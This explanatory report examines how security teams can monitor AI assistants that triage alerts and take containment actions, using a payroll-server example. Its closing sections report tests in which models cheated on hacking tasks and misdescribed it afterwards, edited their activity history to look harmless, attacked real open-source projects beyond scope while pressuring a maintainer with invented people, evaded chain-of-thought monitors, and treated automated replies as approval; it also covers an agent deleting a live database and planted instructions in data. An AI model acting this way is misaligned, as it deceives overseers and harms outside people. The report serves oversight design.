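# Detecting high-risk intended actions and escalation in AI-assisted security operations

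## How security teams work and what AI assistants do in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or outsourced, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates suspicious activity and responds to it. Many of these teams now use AI assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some assistants only summarise and suggest, while others search logs, close alerts, disable user accounts and disconnect servers. They do this through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to run a search, carry out a command or make a change.

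An assistant with that much access can shut down something the business needs or let an attacker through. Security teams therefore want a monitor, a separate check on what the assistant does and concludes. A monitor can examine intended actions, which the assistant has proposed or planned but not yet carried out. It can also look for gaps in the evidence behind a conclusion, or for risk that grows over many steps. What counts as dangerous depends on how the team works.

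### One alert, from detection rule to containment

In a hypothetical case, a company must run payroll at 06:00. At 02:10, a service account (an account used by software rather than a person) logs in to the payroll server from an unfamiliar machine. It then runs an encoded script, a small program converted into a form that people can't read at a glance. Attackers encode scripts to hide what they do, but ordinary administration tools also encode them for routine reasons.

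Long before 02:10, a security engineer wrote a detection rule describing activity worth checking. The payroll server sends its logs to the SIEM (security information and event management), the searchable store of the organisation's security logs and alerts. Software compares the incoming records with the rule, finds a match and raises an alert. Nobody has yet decided anything about this login. Most SOC work starts this way. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of SOC staff said that alerts from security software on individual machines trigger a response from their team, and 78% said the same of automated SIEM alerts.

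Triage comes next. A first-line ("Tier 1") analyst makes the first decision on an alert, which is whether to dismiss it as benign or pass it on for deeper investigation. At two in the morning, that analyst may well work for another company, since organisations often outsource off-hours monitoring. The analyst wants to know whose machine this is, whether anyone moved the payroll job this week, and what the script does once decoded.

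If the answers don't resolve the alert, it goes to a Tier 2 analyst, who might check where else the account has logged in and whether other machines ran the same script. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) places forensics and the search for hidden attackers in a tier above Tier 2.

Containment is a response that limits an attack, such as disabling an account or isolating a machine from the network. Who orders it varies. Crowley describes SOCs with their own response team, organisations where SOC staff and others switch into response roles when an incident starts, and organisations with a separate response department. A SOC manager or chief information security officer oversees them and is responsible for keeping the team's decisions in line with the risks the organisation will accept. Isolating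 the payroll server four hours before payroll runs is partly a business decision, so the night analyst may have to wake someone to approve it.

An investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, according to a survey of 250 IT and security professionals reported in IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026). Prophet Security, which sells an AI product for SOCs, commissioned the survey. The company's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* puts the time from alert to completed investigation at more than two hours. At that pace, the payroll analyst has an answer some time after 04:10.

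### Why most alerts are benign and wrong dismissals stay hidden

Security engineers write rules broadly because narrow rules miss attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) calls the usual result a "benign trigger", meaning that the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. Recognizing this requires local knowledge. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026), an interview study with 25 practitioners, a SOC manager reported that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know about the backup schedule.

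*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) contains the best measurement, Yang and colleagues' count of alerts at one working SOC. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or about two to thirteen alerts a day. Another 27% were attack attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a business explanation. Other SOCs will differ, but the skew is so large that true attacks would still be a small share of alerts even if the proportions varied considerably.

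Better detection doesn't eliminate the problem of false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues trace this argument to the security researcher Axelsson. Suppose 100,000 alerts contain ten real attacks, and a classifier catches all ten while wrongly flagging only 1% of the benign alerts. It would flag about 1,010 alerts, and only about 1% of them would be real attacks.

So analysts dismiss nearly every alert, and they are nearly always right. When they are wrong, they have little way of knowing. If triage passes on a harmless alert, the analyst who investigates it can report back that triage was too cautious. A dismissed attack generates no such report because, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may get no further review. The team discovers the mistake when the attacker does something visible, if at all. ExtraHop, a network security vendor, surveyed organisations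 about ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data for payment. According to ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, nearly 15% had not recognised that they were a target until the ransom demand arrived. Some of those attacks may never have set off an alert, so the figure doesn't measure how often analysts wrongly dismiss attacks.

Respondents to Prophet Security's survey leave about 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it put customer data or business operations at risk. Forty percent had disabled a detection rule, or considered it, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Disabling a rule loses more than dismissing a single alert, because the rule's later alerts are lost too. Both losses matter for judging an AI assistant, since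 the alternative to its triage is often no triage.

### Playbooks, advisers and assistants that act

Before language models, SOCs already had software that could respond to alerts without a person by following a playbook, which sets out the steps to take in a given situation. For the payroll alert, a playbook might have the software disable any service account that logs in from a new machine and runs an encoded script. The software would then disable the account at 02:10, even if payroll depended on it. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, SentinelOne, a vendor of security software, calls these playbooks "fixed decision trees" that break when events depart from the script. SentinelOne has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells the replacement. Fixed playbooks also have an advantage that its pitch leaves out,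 which is that an engineer can read one in advance and know what it will do.

An advising assistant turns plain-language questions into SIEM queries, explains unfamiliar logs and drafts reports, but leaves any changes to a person. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork with such an assistant in a university SOC. Analysts overwhelmingly used its output in their closing reports when it presented its results in a form they could easily verify. Even when they rejected its recommendation, they tended to keep its main findings. On the payroll alert, such an assistant might write a summary by 02:12, but the summary would have no effect until somebody read it.

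An assistant that investigates and acts picks its own next step from what it has found so far. Vendors call such systems "agents" or "agentic". Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* draws the line against advisers at the point where the system goes past detection and carries out containment. In the payroll case, this is the assistant that needs a monitor. It has four options:

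- **Search the logs.** This costs minutes and changes nothing on the server.
- **Dismiss the alert.** If an administrator moved the payroll job to a new machine and forgot to tell anyone, this is correct. If a thief has the account's password, the thief now has the rest of the night.
- **Disable the account.** This stops anyone who is using it, possibly including the payroll software.
- **Isolate the server.** This cuts off an attacker on that machine, and payroll cannot run until someone reconnects it.

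One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed argued for automated response because a wrongly locked account does little harm, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. That is often true, but in this case the next day starts at 06:00.

An AI assistant can investigate alerts without being able to act on them. Dropzone AI, another vendor, told ITPro that its assistant collects evidence in a read-only mode, with no permission to change anything. A read-only assistant cannot wrongly isolate a server, but it can still cause harm if the team lets its verdict close alerts, because a wrong verdict could then dismiss a real threat. Permission lists tend to leave out closing alerts because it looks like paperwork.

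### How far acting assistants have spread

SentinelOne gave the most concrete usage figures in its August 2026 announcement. It said its Purple AI assistant had been investigating alerts autonomously in customers' systems since June, was running more than 8,500 "critical autonomous investigations" a day, and was active at over a third of eligible customers. It also said the assistant had investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts in a single recent weekend. The daily rate would produce more than 17,000 investigations over a weekend, so either fewer run on weekends or the two figures count different things.

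More important, these are investigations, and the announcement does not count accounts disabled or machines isolated. Customers decide where the assistant may act alone and where it must get approval. SentinelOne expected the new features that connect investigations to automated workflows to be generally available only later that quarter.

Surveys cover more teams but measure AI use less precisely. In Dropzone AI's own survey, covered in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 39% of respondents had AI in full production in their SOC, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Strike48, which sells AI agents to SOCs, claimed that 74% of 534 security and IT leaders had deployed agents, up from 36% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. The rise is doubtful because the May figure, from Strike48's *Mind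 the Trust Gap* (2026), came from a different sample of only 100 leaders and described agents in production for a single use case. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint found that just 25% of security teams were actively using agentic AI in defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*.

The range from 25% to 74% reflects differences in definitions more than differences between SOCs. Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, is a useful check because SANS doesn't sell these assistants, though the report had sponsors. Of 444 respondents, 79% used some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow, while 43% used it with no agreed procedure. The question covered much more than language models, so the results don't show how many agents are in use. They do suggest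 that a good share of reported adoption consists of individual analysts using chatbots informally.

The vendors' surveys agree more closely on how much authority agents have. In Strike48's larger survey, 30% of teams gave agents high or full autonomy, while 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. Securonix's *Human-Governed AI Emerges as the Preferred Model for UK Security Operations* (2026) reports that 13% of its 250 British respondents used AI fully autonomously without approval, the lowest share in the four countries surveyed. Assistants that investigate alone are probably common by late 2026, while those that contain attacks without human approval are in a minority of SOCs, though not a negligible one.

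### Two meanings of "escalation"

Security people use "escalation" for two unrelated things, sometimes in the same document. One is escalation to a person, which generally makes things safer. An analyst who escalates the payroll alert hands it to someone more senior, and an assistant can do the same with an alert, an intended action or a doubt.

In "privilege escalation", by contrast, an attacker turns limited access into greater access, for example by moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. More generally, an escalation pattern is a sequence of steps in which access, scope or potential harm grows, even if each step looks acceptable alone. Both attackers and assistants can produce one. For example, the payroll assistant might search one server's logs, get permission to search every server's, disable the service account, and then disable every other account that has used the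 unfamiliar machine. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but together they leave half the finance department unable to log in.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an assistant triages 100 alerts, ten of which are real attacks. The figures are invented.

| | Passed to an analyst | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

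Five measures come out of this table, and Tsegai and colleagues use all of them.

| Measure | What it tells you | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of passed-on alerts that are real attacks | 8 / 20 | 40% |
| Recall | Share of real attacks that reach an analyst | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| False-negative rate | Share of real attacks that the assistant dismisses | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Investigation load | Share of all alerts that go to analysts | 20 / 100 | 20% |
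| Correct dismissals (negative predictive value) | Share of dismissed alerts that are benign | 78 / 80 | 97.5% |

Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%, so it is more useful to compare the false-negative rate with the share of dismissals that are correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 97.5% of this assistant's dismissals are correct, even though the assistant misses one attack in five. The share of correct dismissals is even more misleading when attacks are rarer. In the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, a program that dismissed every alert unread would miss every attack, yet 99.99% of its dismissals would be correct.

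Investigation load is similarly misleading, because the same program would reduce it to zero. One assistant design that Tsegai and colleagues tested sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, but it dismissed 54.2% of the attack-related alerts.

The measures also depend on what is labelled an attack. Of the 225 attack-related alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' test set, 220 came from an intruder probing a web server for hidden pages and known weaknesses. Yang and colleagues separated true attacks from attempts that compromised nothing. A false-negative rate measured under one labelling scheme doesn't apply under the other.

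A working SOC can calculate precision and investigation load from its records, because analysts look at everything that reaches them. The false-negative rate is much harder to measure, since someone has to reopen dismissed alerts to find the missed attacks. In the invented table, an analyst who re-examined ten dismissals at random would spend twelve and a half hours, at 75 minutes each, for about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one of the two missed attacks.

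## What makes an action high-risk

Precision and the false-negative rate count every error equally. Wrongly isolating a spare laptop and wrongly isolating the payroll server each count as one mistake, though only the second could leave staff unpaid. A monitor needs to distinguish these mistakes before they happen. An action is high-risk if taking it by mistake could cause serious, widespread or hard-to-reverse harm, and five properties of the action help predict that harm.

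### Five properties

The first factor is how hard the action is to undo, which depends on more than whether an undo command exists. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a system exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever took the action already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Disabling the payroll account meets the first condition because the earlier state was just "enabled". It fails the second if the assistant has permission to disable accounts but not to enable them.

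An action's reach is the number of systems or people it affects. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents respond to risk, separates the things an action affects directly from those that depend on them. For example, isolating the payroll server directly affects one machine, but everyone on the payroll depends on it.

Changes to access are a separate source of risk because they can be hard to undo, for instance when they lock out the administrator who would reverse them. They can also let an assistant do more than it could before. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of agent action and places creating further agents, or giving another agent credentials, highest.

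Some actions destroy evidence. Wiping the payroll server and reinstalling its software may remove an intruder, but it also removes the traces that would show what the intruder did, or whether there was one. Even a restart erases anything stored only in the machine's memory. Isolation can be less destructive. According to Microsoft, a machine isolated by its Defender security software stays connected to the security services analysts need to investigate.

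The last property is whether the action affects people outside the organisation. An assistant could get a quick verdict by uploading the encoded script to a public malware-scanning site, but strangers may then be able to download the script and any password it contains. Waghmare and Sufi classify disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when someone can delete the original message.

Here is how three possible actions in the payroll case compare.

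| Action | Undoing it | Reach | Access | Evidence | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the service account | Easy for an administrator | The payroll run | Removed | Intact | Not directly affected |
| Wipe the payroll server | Needs a good backup | The server and the payroll run | Unchanged | Destroyed | Not directly affected |
| Upload the script to a public site | Impossible once someone has copied it | One file | Exposed if the script holds a password | Intact | Can read the script |

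A security team could reasonably label all three actions "high severity", but that label doesn't identify the precaution each one needs. The team needs someone who can switch the account back on by 06:00 before disabling it, a copy of the disk before wiping the server, and a check for passwords in the script before uploading it.

A single "high-risk" label can also hide which kinds of risk an AI model handles badly. Shang and colleagues gave 20 models records of unfinished tasks, asked for the next action, and varied one property of the situation at a time. Among cases that a model had originally handled safely, the response became unsafe in 45 of 86 when nobody could review the action before it took effect, and in 14 of 78 when more people or systems were affected. AI judges scored the responses, and in a validation sample such judges agreed with people about 79% of the time, so the exact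 rates are uncertain, but the difference is large enough that it would be useful to report the two results separately.

### Expected loss

The five properties describe how bad a mistake could be. They don't describe how likely it is. Expected loss combines the two:

expected loss = chance that the action is mistaken × loss if it is mistaken

Research on AI agents uses similar reasoning. The evaluator in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), for example, weighs both the likelihood and severity of a bad outcome.

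Context changes both how likely an action is to be a mistake and how much harm the mistake would do. If the assistant finds a record showing that an administrator moved the payroll job yesterday, isolation is much more likely to be a mistake. If payroll finished an hour ago, the same mistake would do much less harm. Shang and colleagues illustrate the effect on harm with a request to shut down a computer at midnight, which is more dangerous if the computer is an intensive-care monitor than if it is running video-editing software.

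Doing nothing also has an expected loss, equal to the chance that the attack is real times the damage it would do if it continued. Suppose the same alert appears on three machines, and each alert has a 20% chance of being a real attack. The losses in this example are hypothetical.

| Machine | Loss if isolation is mistaken | Loss if an attack continues | Expected loss from isolating | Expected loss from doing nothing |
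|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laptop | $200 | $20,000 | $160 | $4,000 |
| Payroll server at 02:10 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Server that handles every login | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

Isolating the laptop is worthwhile even if the chance of a real attack is only about 1%, while for the payroll server that chance would have to exceed one in three. At 07:00, with payroll finished, mistakenly isolating the server might cost only $5,000, and isolating it would clearly be better.

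The login server is the difficult case. Isolating it is slightly better if the chance of a real attack is 20%, but leaving it connected is better at 15%, and nobody can estimate that chance to within five percentage points during an overnight incident. The calculation also slightly overstates the case for isolation, because it assumes that isolating a machine stops the attack and does no harm when the attack is real, whereas isolation stops payroll whether or not the attack is real.

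Isolating the login server and leaving it connected during an attack can both do serious harm. On Windows networks this server is called a domain controller, and isolating it can stop the whole company from logging in, perhaps including the people who would fix the mistake. Attackers target it because the whole company depends on it. Microsoft (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% it is the main machine spreading ransomware. Elsewhere Microsoft applies the 78% to high-value machines in general, so the share for domain controllers alone may be lower.

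Attacks can also move faster than investigations. The British security provider e2e-assure cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they compromise, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. A 75-minute investigation would often finish too late. Aaron Bugal of the security vendor Sophos argued for acting early in comments to PCQuest, saying that some organisations would rather take a reversible precaution than let a possible attack continue.

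There are often options between full isolation and doing nothing. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, Defender's automatic full isolation works only on end-user workstations. For domain controllers and other critical servers, Microsoft offers a narrower containment that blocks the attacker's activity while the server keeps running. In the payroll case, the equivalent would be to block only the unfamiliar machine. This is probably the best option at 02:10, but it would still stop payroll if an administrator had moved the payroll job to that machine.

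This calculation is needed even when confidence is high. Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for Defender's automatic containment, measured as the precision of its detectors on production data. If that figure is right, a 1% chance of a mistake on the login server in the table still gives an expected loss of $10,000. That is more than sixty times the expected loss from isolating the laptop on much weaker evidence.

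### Dismissals, searches and bulk actions

It makes sense to assess the dismissal of an alert by what it allows to continue, because wrong dismissals tend to stay hidden. By the five properties, a dismissal looks harmless, since it changes no system and anyone can reopen the alert with a click. In the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, one in 10,000 alerts was a true attack. If each missed attack cost $200,000, dismissing a random alert there would have an expected loss of $20, which is probably less than the cost of investigating it. Dismissing all of that SOC's alerts would cost at least $480,000 a day. A limit on each individual dismissal would therefore miss most of the risk, which comes from the rule for dismissing alerts and how often the assistant applies it.

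An incident at Meta in March 2026 also shows that an AI's output can do harm without the AI acting on a system directly. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an in-house AI agent posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they weren't approved to view. Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". That description is accurate, but roughly the same description would fit an assistant that wrongly closed an alert.

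The risk of a search also depends on how the tool is used. Checking one account's recent logins carries very little risk, but an assistant could use the same tool to pull every employee's salary and bank details and paste them into a ticket that dozens of people can read. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore rates the risk of each specific tool call, including how much data it requests, rather than giving the tool a single rating.

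Reading private data can also lead to disclosure later, because an agent can leak the data through the web addresses it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see which approval rules would have paused an attack. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval mainly when an agent changed something would have paused 18 of these attacks. A rule that also treated web visits as a possible leak, once the agent had read data, would have paused all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The eleven additional pauses in attack runs all depend on how the researchers modelled web visits, so the benefit may be smaller in other deployments.

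Repeating an action across many machines also makes it harder to undo. Releasing one isolated laptop might take an analyst five minutes, including a check that it is clean. Releasing 5,000 would take more than 400 hours. A bulk command would be quicker, but it would skip the checks, and analysts couldn't run it from their own machines if the assistant had isolated those too. Delay also makes reversal harder because people keep working. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone had edited after the agent's change, the restoration erased the later edit every time.

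### Automatic responses that harmed legitimate systems

Security products have made this sort of mistake at scale. On 13 January 2023, Microsoft's Defender software began deleting shortcuts, the small files people click to open programs. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) gives Microsoft's account. Defender has a rule that stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. A faulty update made the rule match harmless files, mostly shortcuts, and Defender deleted them. Customers lost files only if they had received the update and had set the rule to block. Microsoft gave no total, but one of the queries it supplied checked whether a customer's count of machines exceeded 10,000.

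Fixing the rule did not bring the shortcuts back. Microsoft published scripts that recreated them for a "significant sub-set" of the affected programs, and by 23 January the scripts had reached version 5.0. Later versions also looked for old copies in Windows' own snapshots, which helped only where a snapshot existed. According to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*, some users wrote their own fixes because they had trouble with Microsoft's. Losing one shortcut is trivial, but the rule did damage because it deleted so many and there was no complete saved copy to restore them from.

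The closest match to disabling the payroll account happened in April 2025 in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud login service. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's explanation to customers. Microsoft had found that it was recording some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, and it invalidated those tokens as a precaution. This accidentally raised alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised, and automatic protections then blocked the accounts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) describes lockouts across numerous organisations but gives no total.

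Each account was simple to recover. An administrator could mark the user as safe, or the user could reset the password, as the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros did. The payroll account would be harder to recover because it belongs to software and has no user to notice the problem and reset the password.

A more recent Defender error shows how a false alarm can lead to a second mistake. In *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, Underhill (2026) reports that an update of 30 April flagged legitimate root certificates, which computers use to decide whether to trust websites and programs. Microsoft had added the detection rule quickly after a real incident involving misused certificates, and had made it too broad. Defender removed the legitimate certificates from some machines. In *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*,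 Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert, which issues the certificates, said that a corrected update should restore them automatically. But some organisations had believed the alert and already rebuilt systems from scratch, which an update could not undo.

No comparable case involving an AI security assistant appears to be well documented yet. The closest case involves an AI coding agent at PocketOS, which makes car-rental software. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment in spring 2026 when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this with a command that deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. The hosting provider, Railway, eventually recovered the data.

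### Matching authority to consequence

These cases support a principle that Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, described to IT-Online as automating according to consequence. An assistant can take limited, easily reversed actions with little or no approval. It has less authority over actions that are harder to undo, have wider effects or change access, and some actions are always off limits. He accepts that perhaps 1% or 2% of automatic actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. Microsoft has built a version of this into Defender, which now lets customers specify which response actions they permit on domain controllers and similar systems.

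People who accept the principle can still disagree about how to classify an action. Slankamenac would let an assistant isolate a single machine without asking. Waghmare and Sufi's default policy classifies every change to access or availability as "hard to recover", which means the system should ask each time. Slankamenac seems right about a laptop, because the expected loss from isolating it is small and waiting for approval gives an attacker time to spread. Waghmare and Sufi themselves warn that reversibility is no substitute for judging severity.

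A more serious objection is that nobody may know an action's consequences until it has run. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, PocketOS's provider. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that Google restored access within about 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, servers and networking each needed separate recovery. Railway's workloads on other companies' clouds and on its own machines also became unreachable, because they relied on routing information from a system hosted at Google and their stored copies of it expired. Railway had tested its network for resilience and was still surprised by this dependency, so an outside system deciding whether to suspend the account could hardly have predicted it. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it.

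Even careful study in advance can leave doubt about how reversible an action is. In *Can You Undo It?*, one author reviewed 148 tools, and his reversibility ratings matched the project's draft ratings for only 75. This suggests that the categories are hard to apply, though it isn't a clean measure of human disagreement because he mostly approved ratings suggested by an AI.

The principle still holds, but the objection changes how a team should apply it. Waghmare and Sufi treat any unrecognised action as irreversible until someone has classified it, which is safe but causes more interruptions. A team can also limit the damage from a wrong guess. Since the PocketOS deletion, Railway has let customers undo any deletion within 48 hours, and Microsoft puts a time limit on automatic isolation. Before isolating 5,000 machines, an assistant could isolate ten and check what breaks.

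Sometimes the company knows about a consequence that the assistant doesn't. For example, the company knows that payroll runs at 06:00. Slankamenac argues that a company's leaders have to say in advance which processes are too important to interrupt. If they haven't, the assistant may treat the payroll server like any other machine.

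## What "intent" means for an AI assistant and what a monitor can see of it

When the payroll assistant proposes to disable the service account at 02:20, the night analyst will probably want to know what the assistant is trying to do. That is hard to answer because people use "intent" to mean at least five different things, and a monitor can observe some of them much better than others.

### Five meanings of "intent"

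Suppose the analyst's request was to "look into this alert and deal with it".

| Meaning of "intent" | In the payroll case |
|---|---|
| The action the assistant is about to take | Disable the payroll service account |
| The reason it states | An intruder may have the account's password |
| The goal its behaviour suggests | Closing the alert quickly, since it never checked whether anyone had moved the payroll job |
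| What the user asked for and authorised | "Deal with it", under company rules that let the assistant disable employees' accounts |
| What an attacker planted in the data | A comment in the script, written to look like company policy, telling responders to disable the account |

All five descriptions could be true of the same command. The stated reason is sensible and may be correct, but the behaviour also fits a less favourable explanation. The authorisation is unclear because a rule about employees' accounts doesn't settle what to do with an account that belongs to software. Running the command would also help an attacker who wants payroll to fail.

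Each problem also needs a different remedy. If the stated reason is wrong, someone has to check the facts about the login. If the authorisation is unclear, the assistant should ask the analyst, and the company should fix the rule. If planted text prompted the command, blocking the command isn't enough, because the same text may have distorted everything else the assistant concluded that night.

We can describe the goal that behaviour suggests without deciding whether a language model wants things. The description summarises a pattern in the behaviour and can be inaccurate.

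### What each kind of evidence shows

The tool call is the best evidence of what will happen next. It names the operation and the target, so a monitor can tell that the assistant is about to disable one account and not forty. It doesn't show the consequences, such as disrupting a payroll system that depends on the account. The name in a tool call can also refer to a different target than people assume. In July 2026 the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about a hacking exercise in which the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Checking the target's name against the instructions would not have revealed the mistake, because the names matched.

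A written plan shows the steps the assistant expects to take. If the payroll plan is to check the login, look for the script on other machines and then disable the account, a monitor can flag the 06:00 deadline before the assistant changes anything. But the assistant may abandon the plan when a search turns up something unexpected. Plans are also often vague. "Contain the threat" could mean blocking one unfamiliar machine or isolating the payroll server, so the tool calls still need to be checked even after the plan is approved.

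Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that this reasoning often isn't a reliable guide to the real reason for an action. In these tests, each model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the task's scope to gain a shortcut, without assuming any intention to deceive. Another language model then read the reasoning and actions from each run and labelled the cheating.

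Every model that AISI examined attempted to cheat in some runs, and the models often wrote no reasoning about it. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding of the rules. It also treats its cheating counts as minimums, because the labelling model may have missed cases.

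OpenAI has since reported that reasoning text is becoming less dependable. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when researchers in OpenAI's tests told the models to alter reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

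OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade monitors that rely on reasoning text under adversarial conditions. This conclusion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it describes what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden reasoning disguised as ordinary text. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reasoning text, a model could receive fewer of them by writing less incriminating text without behaving any better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

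Reasoning text is therefore better evidence for stopping an action than for allowing one. If the payroll assistant writes that the analyst probably wouldn't want the account disabled and then tries to disable it, the monitor has an excellent reason to intervene. Reasoning that mentions only a possible intruder is very little evidence that the action should be allowed.

A history of actions shows, without relying on the assistant's own explanation, which records it checked, how often it retried after a refusal and whether its searches spread to unrelated systems. But several goals can fit the same history. An assistant that never looked at the change records may have been rushing to close the alert, or its search may have timed out. Histories can also be unreliable when the assistant can edit them. In one AISI test in July 2026, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project.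 When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it appear harmless. A SOC should therefore take the history from logs that the assistant can't alter.

### Models that exceeded their scope in security tests

That agent was taking part in a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI describes the tests, a total of 122 runs across seven models, in its *Incident Report* (2026) on unsanctioned agent behaviour. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block hacking. It had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

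In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test's scope. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. It tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

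By subtraction, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of scope, compared with one of Sol's 35. These aren't reliable as general rates, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope, but other agents went out of scope with correct instructions. AISI still can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

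AISI's September tests of GPT-6 Astra avoided that danger by simulating the response to every tool call. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, other models generated these responses, so Astra couldn't reach a real network. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs.

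The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment. Socket reports that it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't address internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. Financial Express notes that Astra often recognised the scope of the task in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The same mistake could easily happen in a SOC. If the payroll assistant asks a ticketing system for permission at 02:20 and gets back a stock message about trusting responders to act, nobody has approved the action. A monitor should look for a decision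 from a named person with the authority to make it.

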